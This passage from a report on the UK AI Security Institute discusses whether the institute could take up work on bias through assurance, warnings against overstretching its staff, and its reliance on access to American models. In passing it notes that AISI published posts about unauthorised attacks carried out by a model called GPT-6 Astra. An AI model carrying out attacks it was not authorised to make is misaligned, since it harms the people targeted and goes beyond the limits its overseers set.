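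AISI could return to working on bias through assurance. In 2025, Peter Kyle named the government's assurance programme as one of the places that would deal with bias. If AISI helped write requirements for firms that check AI in hospitals or benefits offices, it could include a test of whether an AI system works equally well for different groups. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't propose this, and they acknowledge that a larger role in assurance would take AISI beyond its present remit and require a political decision.

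They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and say it should not become a research funder. Much of AISI's support for research on hospitals, councils and workplaces has come through grants. If ministers followed that advice without adding staff to the in-house teams, AISI might do less societal research even as it became less dependent on early access.

AISI did not visibly turn to societal subjects during the 17 days. Its posts then were about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, the security of its own tests, and possibly a tool for reading records of agents' work. This is weak evidence against the idea, because nobody could design, run and publish a large participant study in 17 days. A better test would be whether AISI's plans for 2027 include more research on products already in use.

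Even that research depends on some access to American models. Manthorpe wrote in mid-2026 that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models, had caused major panic among AI thinkers outside the United States. If a model were unavailable in Britain, AISI could not easily give it to volunteers, though it would also affect fewer people there. Access to models that people have already downloaded is more secure, but results from them may not apply to the chatbots most people use.
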